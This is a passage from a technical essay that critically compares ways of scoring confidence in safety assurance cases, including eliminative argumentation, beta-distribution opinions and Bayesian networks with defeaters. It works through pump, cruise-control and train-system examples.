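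That is hard to defend when the doubt was groundless. If the log settles which version the technicians tested, B is false, and the assessor has no reason to trust the alarm less than she did before the reviewer made a mistake. The penalties also add up. Two refuted defeaters, each with a strength of 0.5, leave a claim at 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, the same as a single unanswered defeater would. Three leave it at 0.4. A claim with three refuted defeaters would then rank below a claim with one unanswered defeater, which would give developers a reason to discourage questions.

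Partial recovery makes more sense for a doubt that has become less likely without going away. Suppose the engineer finds a log with a smudged date, which lowers D2's probability, p, from 0.2 to 0.05. By the earlier formula, 0.95 − 0.45p, confidence in the alarm claim rises from 0.86 to 0.9275, still below the 0.95 of a full recovery. How much confidence recovers depends on how much less likely the doubt has become and how much damage it would do if true. Besnard and Hunter's rule uses only the pattern of attacks and neither of these quantities. But its figures rank arguments and are not probabilities, so 0.667 doesn't mean that the alarm has a one in three chance of being defective.

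In practice, most refutations leave some doubt, since a build log can be wrong too. *Certus* (2025), which presents a language for calculating confidence in assurance cases, uses a fuzzy set, a set to which things can belong partly, to represent how credible a defeater is. A credible defeater lowers confidence in the claim above it. Before calculating anything, the software checks that the assessor's formulas obey twelve rules for handling defeaters. Such a method can represent a doubt that the engineer's log has weakened but not eliminated.

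### When a refutation adds confidence

Whether refuting a defeater restores confidence or adds to it depends partly on the assessor's starting point. Suppose an assessor had never thought about software versions and had 0.95 confidence in the alarm claim. Her confidence falls to 0.86 when she considers D2 and returns to 0.95 when she sees the log, so she has only recovered what she lost. A colleague who knew that the technicians kept poor records might have given D2 a probability of 0.2 all along. He started at 0.86, so the same log raises his confidence to 0.95 for the first time.

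Refuting a defeater adds confidence only because the check could have gone the other way. If the log had shown the older version, his confidence would have fallen to 0.5. Averaged over the two possible results, his confidence stays at the 0.86 where it started, so he could not have expected the investigation to raise it.

By the formula, refuting D2 raises his confidence by 0.45p, which is 0.09 if he gave D2 a probability of 0.2 and only 0.0045 if he gave it 0.01. If he gave it a probability of zero, refuting it adds nothing. We can use this result to judge eliminative argumentation, the method that relies most heavily on the idea that removing doubts builds confidence.

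### From Bacon to the Software Engineering Institute

Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that a scientific theory could be established by refuting the reasons it might be false. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed this idea, eliminative induction, into a system of "Baconian probability". If people have identified n reasons to doubt a hypothesis and eliminated i of them, its Baconian probability is i/n. Goodenough and colleagues applied Cohen's measure to assurance cases in their 2012 report, and by 2015 the Software Engineering Institute had turned it into a full method and notation.

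Eliminative induction is partly a response to confirmation bias. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) cites the official review's finding that everyone involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown for 30 years. An engineer who believes this can collect supporting evidence indefinitely. In eliminative induction, a successful test counts as support only when the engineer says which reason for doubt it removes.

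The notation i/n is not a fraction, although it looks like one. In a 2013 paper, Goodenough and colleagues write it as i|n, read "i out of n". They would not simplify 2|4 to 1|2, because two doubts remain in the first case and only one in the second. Zero out of n means that nobody has yet removed any of the doubts, whereas an ordinary probability of zero would mean that the claim is false.

Eliminative argumentation reverses the usual safety argument. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, developers try to refute the claim that the system is unsafe, and so establish that it is not unsafe. In classical logic, this is equivalent to showing that it is safe, but the argument still depends on a complete list of hazards.

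### Counting the doubts about a small program

The 2012 report uses the example of a program with four blocks of code, each of which runs from start to finish once entered. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, one that causes a failure every time the block runs. A single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 successfully.

There are four rebutting defeaters, one for each block that might contain such an error. The test eliminates three of them (3/4). One undercutting defeater is that successful runs might not show that there are no egregious errors. A short proof eliminates it, because the inference follows from the definition of an egregious error (1/1). Three undermining defeaters concern the test itself: the method for judging success may be wrong, the results may belong to another version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be inaccurate. Nobody has dealt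 with these (0/3), so the claim scores 4/8 in total.

Goodenough and colleagues compare this with a calculation in ordinary probability. If each block has a 0.001 chance of containing an egregious error, the program has a 0.996 chance of being free of them before any test. After the test, this rises to 0.999, leaving aside doubts about the test itself. They find this growth unimpressive and think that a rise from 0/4 to 3/4 better explains why the test matters. But the chance of an error has fallen by three quarters, from about 0.004 to 0.001. The remaining chance of error therefore shows the same improvement as the count, and the calculation also shows that an egregious error was unlikely from the start.

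To combine counts up the tree, Goodenough and colleagues pool the defeaters. Suppose one subclaim has i of its m defeaters eliminated, another has j of n, and the step joining them to the parent claim has k of p. If no defeater appears twice, the parent's count is:

(i + j + k) / (m + n + p)

For example, the developers of the pump might have eliminated two of three doubts about the alarm and three of five about air in the line, but not the doubt that they have missed a hazard. They have then eliminated five of the nine doubts about the parent claim, written 5/9. If all three doubts about the alarm concern the test rig and are also among the five about air in the line, we count them only once, which leaves three of six doubts eliminated, or 3/6.

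Only the most specific doubts count. The 2013 paper's argument about a keypad with unambiguous markings contains eight defeaters, but two are general doubts that the engineers have replaced with more detailed ones. They have eliminated four of the other six. The two remaining doubts are that the people who tried the keypad were not typical and that the conditions in which they used it were not typical.

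### What the count leaves out

The count gives every refuted defeater the same weight, although some matter more than others. By the earlier calculation, refuting a doubt like D2, with a probability of 0.2, is worth twenty times as much as refuting one with a probability of 0.01. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that the count should reflect the likelihood or importance of each defeater. In 2013 they wrote that the count is not very interesting and that the remaining doubts matter most, because engineers can look at them and decide whether to do more work. This is good advice, but someone who follows it is relying on the list of doubts and hardly needs the count.

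A team can also improve its score by listing trivial doubts. If the developers of the small program add sixteen such doubts and dismiss them all, the score for rebutting defeaters rises from 3/4 to 19/20, although block 3 is still untested. Goodenough and colleagues reply that nobody should compare scores from different arguments. They point out that their program has only two paths through it. If the developers had argued over paths instead of blocks, the same test would have eliminated one of two doubts, giving 1/2 instead of 3/4. One source of doubt remains in either case. The reply is correct, but it means that a manager cannot use the scores to choose between two designs, or even between two ways of arguing for the same design.

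Additional evidence may also leave the count of eliminated defeaters unchanged. Suppose a defeater is that more than one failure has occurred in 15,000 tests, and the developers eliminate it with 15,000 successful tests. Another 15,000 successes would add nothing to the count, though most assessors would surely become more confident. The developers could get credit for the extra tests by stating a more demanding defeater, but then the count depends on how they word their doubts.

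The count is most misleading when investigation confirms a doubt. If the developers eliminate D2 and D3 but confirm that the alarm once stayed silent (D1), the alarm claim has a count of 2/3 even though it is false. Goodenough and colleagues say that developers who cannot eliminate a defeater must either fix the system or change the claim, for example by limiting it to temperatures above freezing if the system fails in the cold. Until they do, 2/3 could mean either that the remaining doubt has been confirmed or that nobody has investigated it.

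Finally, Baconian confidence is based only on the doubts someone has listed, so a team that thinks of four doubts and removes them all has "total" confidence. Diemert and colleagues therefore list the possibility of a missing doubt as a doubt of its own. If engineers have analysed how a component might fail, a reviewer can ask whether they found every failure mode. The engineers might answer that experienced people used a systematic method. Some doubt will remain, and Diemert and colleagues would report it to those responsible as a risk. That is more honest than reporting a perfect score, but a count would still include everything the team may have overlooked as only one doubt among many.

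### Replacing the count with levels of confidence

Diemert and colleagues keep the practice of raising and answering doubts but drop the arithmetic. They also speak of "resolving" a doubt instead of eliminating it, since engineers often can't remove a doubt completely and instead reduce it to an acceptable level. They write an inference rule into the argument to specify how much confidence a particular combination of evidence provides, on a scale of unknown, low, moderate and high.

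Their introductory example is a sorting routine that may contain a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it doesn't, because neither can prove the absence of defects. Adding a formal proof raises confidence to high. If the proof is not yet available, the assurance case shows the current level of confidence and what would increase it. A defeater can therefore be refuted in stages, with confidence in the claim rising at each stage.

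The levels avoid some of the trouble with counting, because a list of trivial doubts doesn't turn moderate confidence into high. But they depend on the judgement of whoever writes the rules, and Diemert and colleagues ask those writers to justify each rule. It is still unclear how much remaining doubt about the evidence a rule can tolerate before the level should drop. Diemert and colleagues reject zero as impractical for real systems and describe calculating the limit as a subject of continuing research.

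### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, turn each count into a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. They set its parameter α to the number of doubts eliminated and its parameter β to the number remaining. Raising α moves the peak towards 1, raising β moves it towards 0, and raising either generally makes the curve narrower. A count of 8/10 gives a narrower curve than 4/5 because the assessor has considered more doubts.

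A known correspondence between beta curves and opinions, due to Audun Jøsang, then gives three numbers that add up to 1: belief in the claim, disbelief in it, and uncertainty, which is what remains when there is too little information for either. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, report values for two examples with 60 defeaters. Their figures fit these formulas, where i is the number eliminated and n the total:

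- belief = i / (n + 2)
- disbelief = (n − i) / (n + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (n + 2)

The research institute fortiss has built the method into its engineering tool AutoFOCUS. Users enter counts only for the lowest claims, and the tool calculates the rest as weighted sums. It colours the numbers from red to green as belief grows. In an example from fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, the developers have ruled out 15 of 29 defeaters.

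| Defeaters ruled out | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 15 of 29 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 25 of 60 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 45 of 60 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

(Rounding explains why some rows add up to 0.99.)

Each of the 14 defeaters that the developers have not ruled out adds to disbelief and reduces uncertainty. When nobody has raised any doubts, uncertainty is total. If a reviewer then writes down ten questions and nobody answers them, disbelief rises to 0.83 and uncertainty falls to 0.17, although nobody has learned anything about the system. Cohen's measure would give 0/10, which Goodenough and colleagues explicitly say means there is no information, but the conversion treats that score as strong evidence that the claim is false.

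Counting the remaining doubts as disbelief is partly defensible. Duan and colleagues describe an assessor who goes through every doubt and either eliminates it or decides that it cannot be eliminated. A doubt that remains after a serious attempt to remove it does count somewhat against the claim. But the two numbers in the tool do not distinguish such doubts from ones that nobody has investigated. It seems better to count only doubts that have been confirmed or could not be eliminated as disbelief, and to add the uninvestigated ones to uncertainty. If nobody had yet looked at any of the 14, belief would still be 15/31, or 0.48, but disbelief would be 0 and uncertainty 0.52. A manager could then see that the case needs more work, rather than concluding that the evidence is almost evenly divided.

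Duan and colleagues address the objection that doubts differ in importance. They give every piece of evidence and every subclaim one of five weights, from 0.5 for very low impact to 2 for very high. Their example is an X-ray scanner that must not deliver too much radiation. The developers have eliminated 11 of 13 doubts about its software and 5 of 17 about a hardware timer, or 16 of 30 in all. After weighting the software more heavily, Duan and colleagues get 43.5/61, which raises belief from 0.50 to 0.69 by the formulas above. The weights also halve uncertainty, from 0.06 to 0.03, because the 30 doubts now count as 61. An assessor shouldn't become better informed just by deciding that some doubts matter more, so the weights would need rescaling to keep the total at 30.

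They also question whether pooling is right for this scanner, since too much radiation gets through only if both the software and the timer fail. They therefore use the better count, 11/13, for the whole system and set aside the 12 open doubts about the timer. This is reasonable if the software alone can keep the scanner safe, but it requires a separate argument that a faulty timer cannot interfere with the software. Redundant subsystems raise the same problem in Assurance 2.0.

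Pooling can also hide a serious gap. Suppose a case has 21 hazards with five doubts each. The developers have eliminated every doubt about 20 of the hazards and none about the last. They have eliminated 100 of the 105 doubts, so belief is 0.93, though nobody has shown that the last hazard is under control. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found that six of the twelve techniques they examined could hide missing or contrary evidence in this way. One of the six was an earlier method by Duan and colleagues that started from assessors' opinions instead of counts of defeaters.

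### Experience on real systems

Diemert and colleagues illustrate their levels with part of an air traffic control argument that draws on a safety case Raytheon Canada developed for Canada's air navigation service. Each aircraft has a code that identifies it to the control software. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, a controller's screen might show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The claim is that codes are unique except for tolerably short periods.

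One doubt is that an aircraft may arrive from another airspace with a code already in use. The engineers answer that the system detects the duplicate and the people involved resolve it in time. Software tests, simulations and past field data support the claim about detection. A further doubt is that the simulations may not cover enough operating conditions. The engineers have evidence that they based the simulations on real operations, but they do not yet have the analysis of whether the simulations cover the known hazards. Under the stated rule, confidence on this point is low. Because the answer to the original doubt depends on this point, the engineers cannot claim high confidence that they have resolved that doubt either. A reader can use the argument to trace the low confidence to the missing analysis.

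The method originally allowed only defeaters directly beneath a claim, but in practice Diemert and colleagues found it useful to break a complicated claim into subclaims first. They also accept that nearly every real system leaves some doubts that nobody can resolve.

Engineers have also applied eliminative argumentation to the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. This system removes the particle beams from the ring before they can damage the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby note that Diemert and Joyce, among others, report success with the method on real systems. Such reports are good evidence that engineers can build large arguments this way and find it worthwhile. They are much weaker evidence that the scores are meaningful, because engineers can benefit from writing down and answering doubts even if the top claim's score means very little.

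Graydon and Holloway suggest ways to test the scores directly. Researchers could ask several teams to each write a safety argument for the same system, then check whether a technique gives similar confidence for each acceptable argument. They could also check historical records to see whether systems with higher scores had fewer accidents, though accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential. A raw count would probably do badly in the comparison between teams, since the small program scores 3/4 or 1/2 after the same test, depending on whether its engineers divide the argument by blocks or by paths.

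## Defeaters in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent how serious a doubt is and how likely it is to be mistaken, which a count of eliminated doubts cannot. The network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and arrows show which nodes depend on which. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the nodes it depends on.

### From a tree of claims to a network

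Hobbs and Lloyd (2012) turned assurance arguments into Bayesian networks in *The Application of Bayesian Belief Networks to Assurance Case Preparation*. Each claim and each piece of evidence becomes a node, and an arrow runs from every subclaim to its parent claim. The assessor enters a degree of belief between 0 and 1 for each node at the bottom, and software calculates the values for the other nodes.

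BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* explains why a company might want a Bayesian network as well as an ordinary diagram. The company drew its argument in Goal Structuring Notation because external auditors expected that format. It built the network to convince its own safety engineers, who wanted to express doubt and give some parts of the argument more weight than others. For instance, they could doubt the quality of a team's training even when nobody could dispute that the team had received it.

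Suppose the pump's developers claim that a stoppage never goes unnoticed. They offer two subclaims: the alarm sounds whenever flow stops, and a nurse can hear it from anywhere on the ward. Each subclaim may be true or false, so the parent claim's conditional probability table has four rows. With ten subclaims it would have 1,024, and no expert could fill them in sensibly. Hobbs and Lloyd's method asks for a few parameters instead and calculates the rows:

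- The combinator is AND if the parent claim needs all its subclaims, and OR if any one of them could support it.
- Each subclaim has a link weight between 0 and 1. In an AND step, this is the share of belief in the parent that the assessor would lose if that subclaim were false and everything else were perfect.
- The leakage, in an AND step, is the doubt that remains even if every subclaim is true.

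The probability in each row of an AND table is 1 − leakage, multiplied by (1 − link weight) for every false subclaim. Engineers call this a noisy AND because a false subclaim lowers belief in the parent without necessarily reducing it to zero. Suppose the alarm has a link weight of 0.7 rather than 1 because nurses also look at the pump occasionally, audibility has a link weight of 0.5, and the leakage is 0.05.

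| The alarm sounds | A nurse can hear it | Calculation | Belief in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| True | False | 0.95 × 0.5 | 0.48 |
| False | True | 0.95 × 0.3 | 0.29 |
| False | False | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.14 |

The software then weights each row by its probability and adds the results. If belief in the subclaims is 0.95 and 0.9, and they are independent, the sum simplifies to a product:

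0.95 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.05) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.87

The shortcut gets the last row wrong. If the alarm is silent, it makes no difference whether a nurse could have heard it, so the last two rows should both be 0.29. The noisy AND instead lowers the parent's probability for both failures. An author who notices this can correct the row by hand.

Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, illustrate an OR step with an algorithm that has two independent kinds of support. The engineers are 90% confident that they ran and recorded the tests correctly, but the tests cover so few cases that their link weight is only 0.17. The other support is a formal proof, which has a weight of 1 because it would be conclusive if correct. Nobody has checked the proof, and confidence in it is 50%. With no leakage, belief in the algorithm is 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17)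 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.58. Full confidence in the tests would raise this to only 0.585, while 90% confidence in the proof would raise it to 0.92. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the engineers should spend their time on the proof.

Unlike Assurance 2.0, a Bayesian network has to specify what to believe about a parent claim when a subclaim is false. A link weight of 1 in an AND step means the parent claim is certainly false whenever the linked subclaim is false. The author has to supply this as new information about the system, because the original argument doesn't imply it.

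### Twelve rules for handling defeaters

Diemert, Millet and colleagues (2024), in *Including Defeaters in Quantitative Confidence Assessments for Assurance Cases*, added defeaters to the method. They began with twelve rules that any numerical treatment should obey. (A later list has eleven, because it merges the rule about adding a defeater that nobody finds credible with the rule about resolving one.)

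| Purpose | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adding defeaters | Adding a credible defeater lowers belief in the claim. | A real reason for doubt should have some effect. |
| | Adding a defeater that nobody finds credible does not lower belief in the claim. | An empty objection is no evidence against anything. |
| | Authors can divide a defeater into narrower ones that support it. | Large groups of doubts are otherwise hard to read. |
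| | Authors can weight defeaters separately from how credible they are. | Two equally well-founded doubts may differ in importance. |
| Resolving defeaters | Resolving a defeater never lowers belief in the claim. | Answering an objection should not count against the claim. |
| | Belief can reach its maximum only if every defeater is resolved. | Certainty is inconsistent with an open doubt. |
| | The diagram can mark resolved defeaters. | Readers need to see which doubts are closed. |
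| | Assessors can give a residual defeater a value that affects the claims above it. | Some doubts remain in real systems, and the top figure should reflect them. |
| Changing beliefs | More belief in a defeater never raises belief in the claim it attacks. | The two are opposed. |
| | Less belief in a defeater never lowers belief in that claim. | The same opposition applies in reverse. |
| | More belief in a claim that rebuts a defeater never raises belief in the defeater. | A stronger answer should not strengthen the doubt. |
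| | Less belief in that rebutting claim never lowers belief in the defeater. | A weaker answer should not weaken the doubt. |

These requirements fix only the direction in which belief moves, not how far, so a formula that lowered belief by a millionth for every credible defeater would satisfy them.

In particular, they don't settle how much a claim gains when a defeater is resolved. On the "eliminative" reading, resolving a defeater gives the claim additional support. On the "deductive" reading, it restores at most the support the defeater could have removed, much as refuting one supposed counterexample to a mathematical conjecture does nothing to prove it. On the "strict" reading, any unresolved defeater, however improbable, defeats the claim completely.

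*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses the eliminative reading in its cyberattack example, where refuting a doubt raises confidence above a starting figure that excludes defeaters. The extended network is meant to follow the deductive reading, under which refuting the doubt would leave confidence at the starting figure.

It also measures what its designers call belief rather than confidence, because zero confidence could mean having no information either way, whereas a successful defeater may show that a claim is false. A belief of 0 means that the claim is certainly false, 1 means that it is certainly true, and 0.5 means that uncertainty is greatest. For a defeater, 1 means that the doubt is well founded and 0 that it is entirely unfounded. These values are still subjective probabilities, so the change of name mainly affects how to read the low ones.

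### The extended table

The extension leaves the treatment of subclaims alone and adds one factor for each defeater. For an AND step with independent subclaims and defeaters, the result is:

belief in the parent = (1 − k) × product of [1 − w(1 − c)] × product of [1 − v × d]

Here k is the leakage, c is the belief in a subclaim, w is the subclaim's link weight, d is the belief in a defeater, and v is the defeater's link weight. The first product runs over the subclaims and the second over the defeaters.

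Suppose a claim has a leakage of 0.2 and two defeaters with link weights of 0.8 and 0.7, and all its subclaims are certainly true.

| Defeater with weight 0.8 | Defeater with weight 0.7 | Calculation | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| False | True | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| True | False | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| True | True | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.05 |

A defeater needs its own value before it can affect a claim. If claims or evidence rebut it, the software combines their values as usual and subtracts the result from 1, so a stronger rebuttal gives the defeater a lower value. If narrower defeaters support it, the software combines their values without subtracting. If nobody has answered it, the assessor enters a value directly. The cautious default is 1, which treats an unexamined doubt as certainly true, though 0.5 may be more practical. Marking a defeater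 as defeated sets its value to 0, whatever value the argument against it would give. The method does not cover a defeater with both claims and narrower defeaters beneath it.

The link weight can distinguish refuting a claim from weakening it. Suppose the alarm's clean test record has raised belief in the alarm claim to 0.95. D1, the silent stoppage, needs a weight of 1 because the claim is false if D1 is true. D2, the possibility that the technicians tested older software, should, if true, return the assessor's belief to its starting value of 0.5. This requires a weight of about 0.47, since 0.95 × 0.53 is about 0.5. When belief in D2 is 0.2, the formula gives 0.86, the same result as the averaging calculation.

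But that weight is right only while the tests support the claim. Suppose the technicians lose the test record, and belief in the alarm falls to 0.5 for lack of evidence. D2 now has nothing to undercut, but if D2 is certain, the formula still multiplies belief by 0.53. Belief falls to about 0.26, as though testing the wrong software were evidence that the alarm is broken. An undercutting defeater should move belief back towards what it would be without the evidence, but this formula always moves it towards "false". An author can avoid the mistake by putting D2 beneath an intermediate claim such as "there is a relevant test record", with a link weight of 0.47 from there to the alarm claim. Losing the record makes the intermediate claim false, and D2 then can't lower belief in the alarm any further.

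### The cruise-control example

Diemert and colleagues tested their extension on part of a safety argument for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed by braking or changing the engine's torque. *Certus* reports that belief in the top claim came to 0.39. A later version of the example, revised for clarity, gives 0.67, and its inputs are published, so readers can follow the calculation from the leaves to the top.

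The top claim is that the cruise control does not reduce the vehicle's safety while disengaged. The claim in one branch is that it will not request braking or torque in that state, because a hardware interlock blocks its signals and its software makes no such requests. The claim in the other branch is that braking and torque are the only ways it can affect the vehicle.

The first of the three inputs is an analysis of how the interlock might fail, which concludes that a dangerous failure is highly unlikely. The analysis is assumed to be of low quality, so belief in it is 0.6. The second input is an inspection of the source code, and belief in it is 0.8. The third is an unanswered concern that the cruise control might affect the car's electronics through some unintended pathway. The assessor gives this pathway defeater a value of 0.2.

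| Node | Calculation | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Defeater: the interlock fails and lets signals through | 1 − (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) | 0.20 |
| The interlock blocks signals | 1 − 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The software makes no requests | 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.56 |
| The cruise control will not request braking or torque | (1 − 0.5 × 0.20) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.44) | 0.70 |
| Braking and torque are its only ways to affect the car | 1 − 0.20 | 0.80 |
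| It does not reduce safety while disengaged | 0.702 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.20) | 0.67 |

The 0.7 in the software row comes from a leakage of 0.3, which is included because even a perfect inspection would not prove the software correct. The interlock and the software each have a link weight of 0.5. In the last step, the claim about requests has a weight of 1, and the claim about the only ways to affect the car has a weight of 0.2, on the grounds that an extra pathway would only partly undermine safety.

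The claim about the only ways to affect the car has a belief of 0.80 with no evidence in its favour. Belief is high because only one doubt about the claim is listed, and the assessor thinks that doubt is unlikely. If the doubt were resolved, belief would rise to 1. That conflicts with the deductive reading, on which a claim with no positive support should return only to 0.5. Adding a leakage of 0.5 at this step would fix the problem, reducing belief in the claim to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the top figure to 0.62.

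### How far one defeater moves the top claim

If new evidence changes the assessor's belief in the pathway defeater, the effect on the top-level claim depends on the link weight (0.2 in the example) of the claim that the defeater attacks.

| Belief in the pathway defeater | Top claim, weight 0.2 | Top claim, weight 0.5 | Top claim, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
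| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0 |

With the weight in the example, raising the belief that an unintended pathway exists from 0 to 1 lowers the figure for the top claim by only 0.14. In Assurance 2.0, the open defeater would leave the top claim unsupported whenever that belief is above 0.

A numerical version of the strict reading gives a different result again. If any open defeater sets the claim it attacks to 0, the top figure is 0.56 whatever the belief in the defeater, even 0.01. The attacked claim is fully blocked, but the link weight of 0.2 reduces the effect on the top claim, whereas Assurance 2.0 makes no such reduction.

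The graded answer seems better for a remote suspicion. If the engineers think there is a 2% chance of an unintended pathway, lowering the top figure from 0.702 to 0.699 is roughly proportionate. The graded answer seems much worse once they have confirmed the pathway. A cruise control that definitely interferes with the car's electronics, in ways nobody understands, should presumably delay the car's release, but a reader couldn't tell this from a figure of 0.56. The weight of 0.2 is presumably an average over harmless and dangerous pathways. When engineers find an actual pathway, they can examine what it does and should replace the average with what they learn.

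Marking a defeater as defeated can have a larger effect than new evidence. The argument against the interlock defeater leaves belief in it at 0.20. If a reviewer accepts this as good enough and marks the defeater as defeated, its value becomes 0 and the figure for the top claim rises from 0.67 to 0.75, even though the failure analysis is as poor as before. A tool could limit the problem by showing both figures for the top claim.

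### Where the weights come from

One way to elicit a link weight is to ask an expert how much less she would believe the parent claim if this subclaim were false but everything else were perfect. For OR steps, she instead has to imagine that this subclaim alone is true and everything else is hopeless. The question is clear, but the designers of the extended method found these parameters difficult to apply.

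Their example seems to contain a slip of this kind. They set a leakage of 0.5 on the argument against the interlock defeater because the failure analysis is not enough by itself to reject the doubt. But in an OR step, leakage adds support that the evidence has not supplied, so even a worthless analysis would halve belief in the defeater, and a perfect one would reject it entirely. If the analysis could reject at most half of the doubt, as their explanation suggests, belief in the defeater would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70 instead of 0.20, and the top figure would be 0.49 instead of 0.67.

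The choice of combinator matters even more. The example joins the interlock and the software with AND and gives each a weight of 0.5. An engineer could reasonably object that the two are redundant, since either might keep the car safe if the other failed. Another might insist that the design depends on both.

| How the assessor joins interlock and software | Belief that there will be no requests | Belief in the top claim |
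|---|---|---|
| AND, each with weight 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| AND, each with weight 1 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| OR, each with weight 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The evidence and defeaters are the same in all these rows. If the choice of weights can move the top figure from 0.43 to 0.88, it is hard to see how a hospital or regulator could set an acceptance threshold without also specifying how assessors make that choice.

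Nešić et al. (2021) also found that existing calculations of belief in safety cases can give unrealistic values. They formally define how to turn an argument into a Bayesian network, with different tables for different types of argument step. This would leave people writing arguments less room to choose a combinator arbitrarily, though someone would still have to supply the numbers.

Two common criticisms are that experts find it hard to give accurate and consistent confidence levels, and that software readily combines several rough guesses into something like 73.3662625% when "about 75%" would be more honest. Hobbs and colleagues reply that the figures are only starting points. They are interested in the ratio between the confidence in the top-level claim before and after a change, because it indicates which parts of the argument deserve more work.

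This is a sensible way to use a network, and errors common to both figures may partly cancel. But the ranking of what to work on can depend on the weights. In the original cruise-control network, raising belief in the software claim by 0.1 adds slightly more to the claim above it than raising belief in the interlock claim by the same amount (0.045 against 0.039). If the assessor instead treats the two claims as alternatives joined by OR, improving the interlock claim adds much more (0.044 against 0.020). A team could therefore send its engineers to the wrong component because of a modelling choice unrelated to either component.

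In a large argument, belief in the top claim can be very low even when the weights are right and belief in each bottom claim is high. An argument with three levels and four subclaims at every step has 64 claims at the bottom. If belief in each is 0.95, every link weight is 1 and there is no leakage, belief in the top claim is 0.95^64, or about 0.04. Experts who see such a result tend to distrust the method. They could lower the weights until the answer looks reasonable, but then the result would only reflect the opinion they already had.

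### Defeaters that share a cause

The product formula assumes that the nodes beneath a claim are independent, but defeaters often aren't. Suppose the tests of the pump's alarm and the tests for air in the line used the same rig, and the belief that the rig was out of calibration is 0.2. A reviewer attaches this defeater to both claims. Let every link weight be 1 and everything else be certain.

Each claim then has a belief of 0.8, and the formula gives their parent 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But the same rig tested both claims, so there is a 0.8 probability that it was working and both claims stand. The parent should therefore also have a belief of 0.8. If the rig had tested five subclaims, the formula would give 0.33, but the correct belief would still be 0.8.

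For redundant protections, the error instead makes belief too high. If either of two tested subsystems would keep the pump safe, an OR step gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. But a faulty rig spoils the evidence for both subsystems, so belief should be no higher than 0.8. Overestimating belief is the more dangerous mistake, because engineers rely on redundancy when they cannot trust any single component.

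Dependence makes little difference in the cruise-control fragment because the link weights on both branches are small. If the interlock failure and the unintended pathway had a common cause and always occurred together, the top figure would be 0.69 instead of 0.67.

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause properly. The author creates one node for the state of the rig and draws arrows from it to every claim that depends on the rig, and the software then calculates the cases of a good rig and a bad one separately. It is hard to know which arrows to draw. A tree of claims doesn't record that two test reports came from the same rig, so a program that copies the tree into a network will leave out that connection.

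Hobbs and colleagues took up this problem after someone discovered, once a safety case had been issued, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it. They propose recording who produced each piece of evidence, who approved it and when, and what equipment was involved. A program can then lower confidence in all the evidence that shares a feature and recalculate confidence in the top-level claim.

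One test of this method used a realistic safety case for an imaginary train control system, with 105 nodes, 42 of them evidence. The program detected that an approver named Jane Green had approved a 29-page verification report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 68%. An analysis that changed one node at a time could not have found this effect, because no single report mattered so much.

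The size of the fall depends on how severely the program marks down each doubtful approval, so 68% is better evidence of how heavily the case relied on one person than of how unsafe the train might be. The check is also easy to evade. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, an approver could leave a report unread for a few days and then sign it.

### What a low figure means

Two cruise-control teams might both arrive at a belief of 0.43 in the top claim, for different reasons. One has inspected the source code and found that the software requests braking while disengaged, so it sets the inspection evidence to 0. The other has not inspected the code and enters 0 because it has no evidence. The figure is below the midpoint of the scale, so in both cases it appears to mean that the claim is more likely false than true.

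Perhaps the second team should have entered 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty, which would make the top figure 0.58. But belief in the software claim itself would then be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which indicates mild disbelief even though nobody has found anything wrong with the software. The leakage was supposed to represent the limits of what an inspection can prove, but in the formula it acts as a reason to think the software is faulty.

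A low probability is often correct when a claim depends on many conditions in the world. If a claim requires ten independent conditions and each has a 10% chance of being false, the probability that all ten hold is about 0.35, so the claim is probably false. This reasoning doesn't apply to missing evidence, since an alarm can work without anyone having tested it.

Better numbers remove only part of the ambiguity. An assessor might give a defeater a probability of 0.5 because nobody has investigated it, or because two thorough investigations reached opposite conclusions. A phone call might resolve the first case, but the second may require a manager to decide whether to redesign the part. The network propagates the same 0.5 in both cases, so someone who sees only the top-level probability cannot tell which problem she has.

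## Methods that keep disbelief apart from uncertainty

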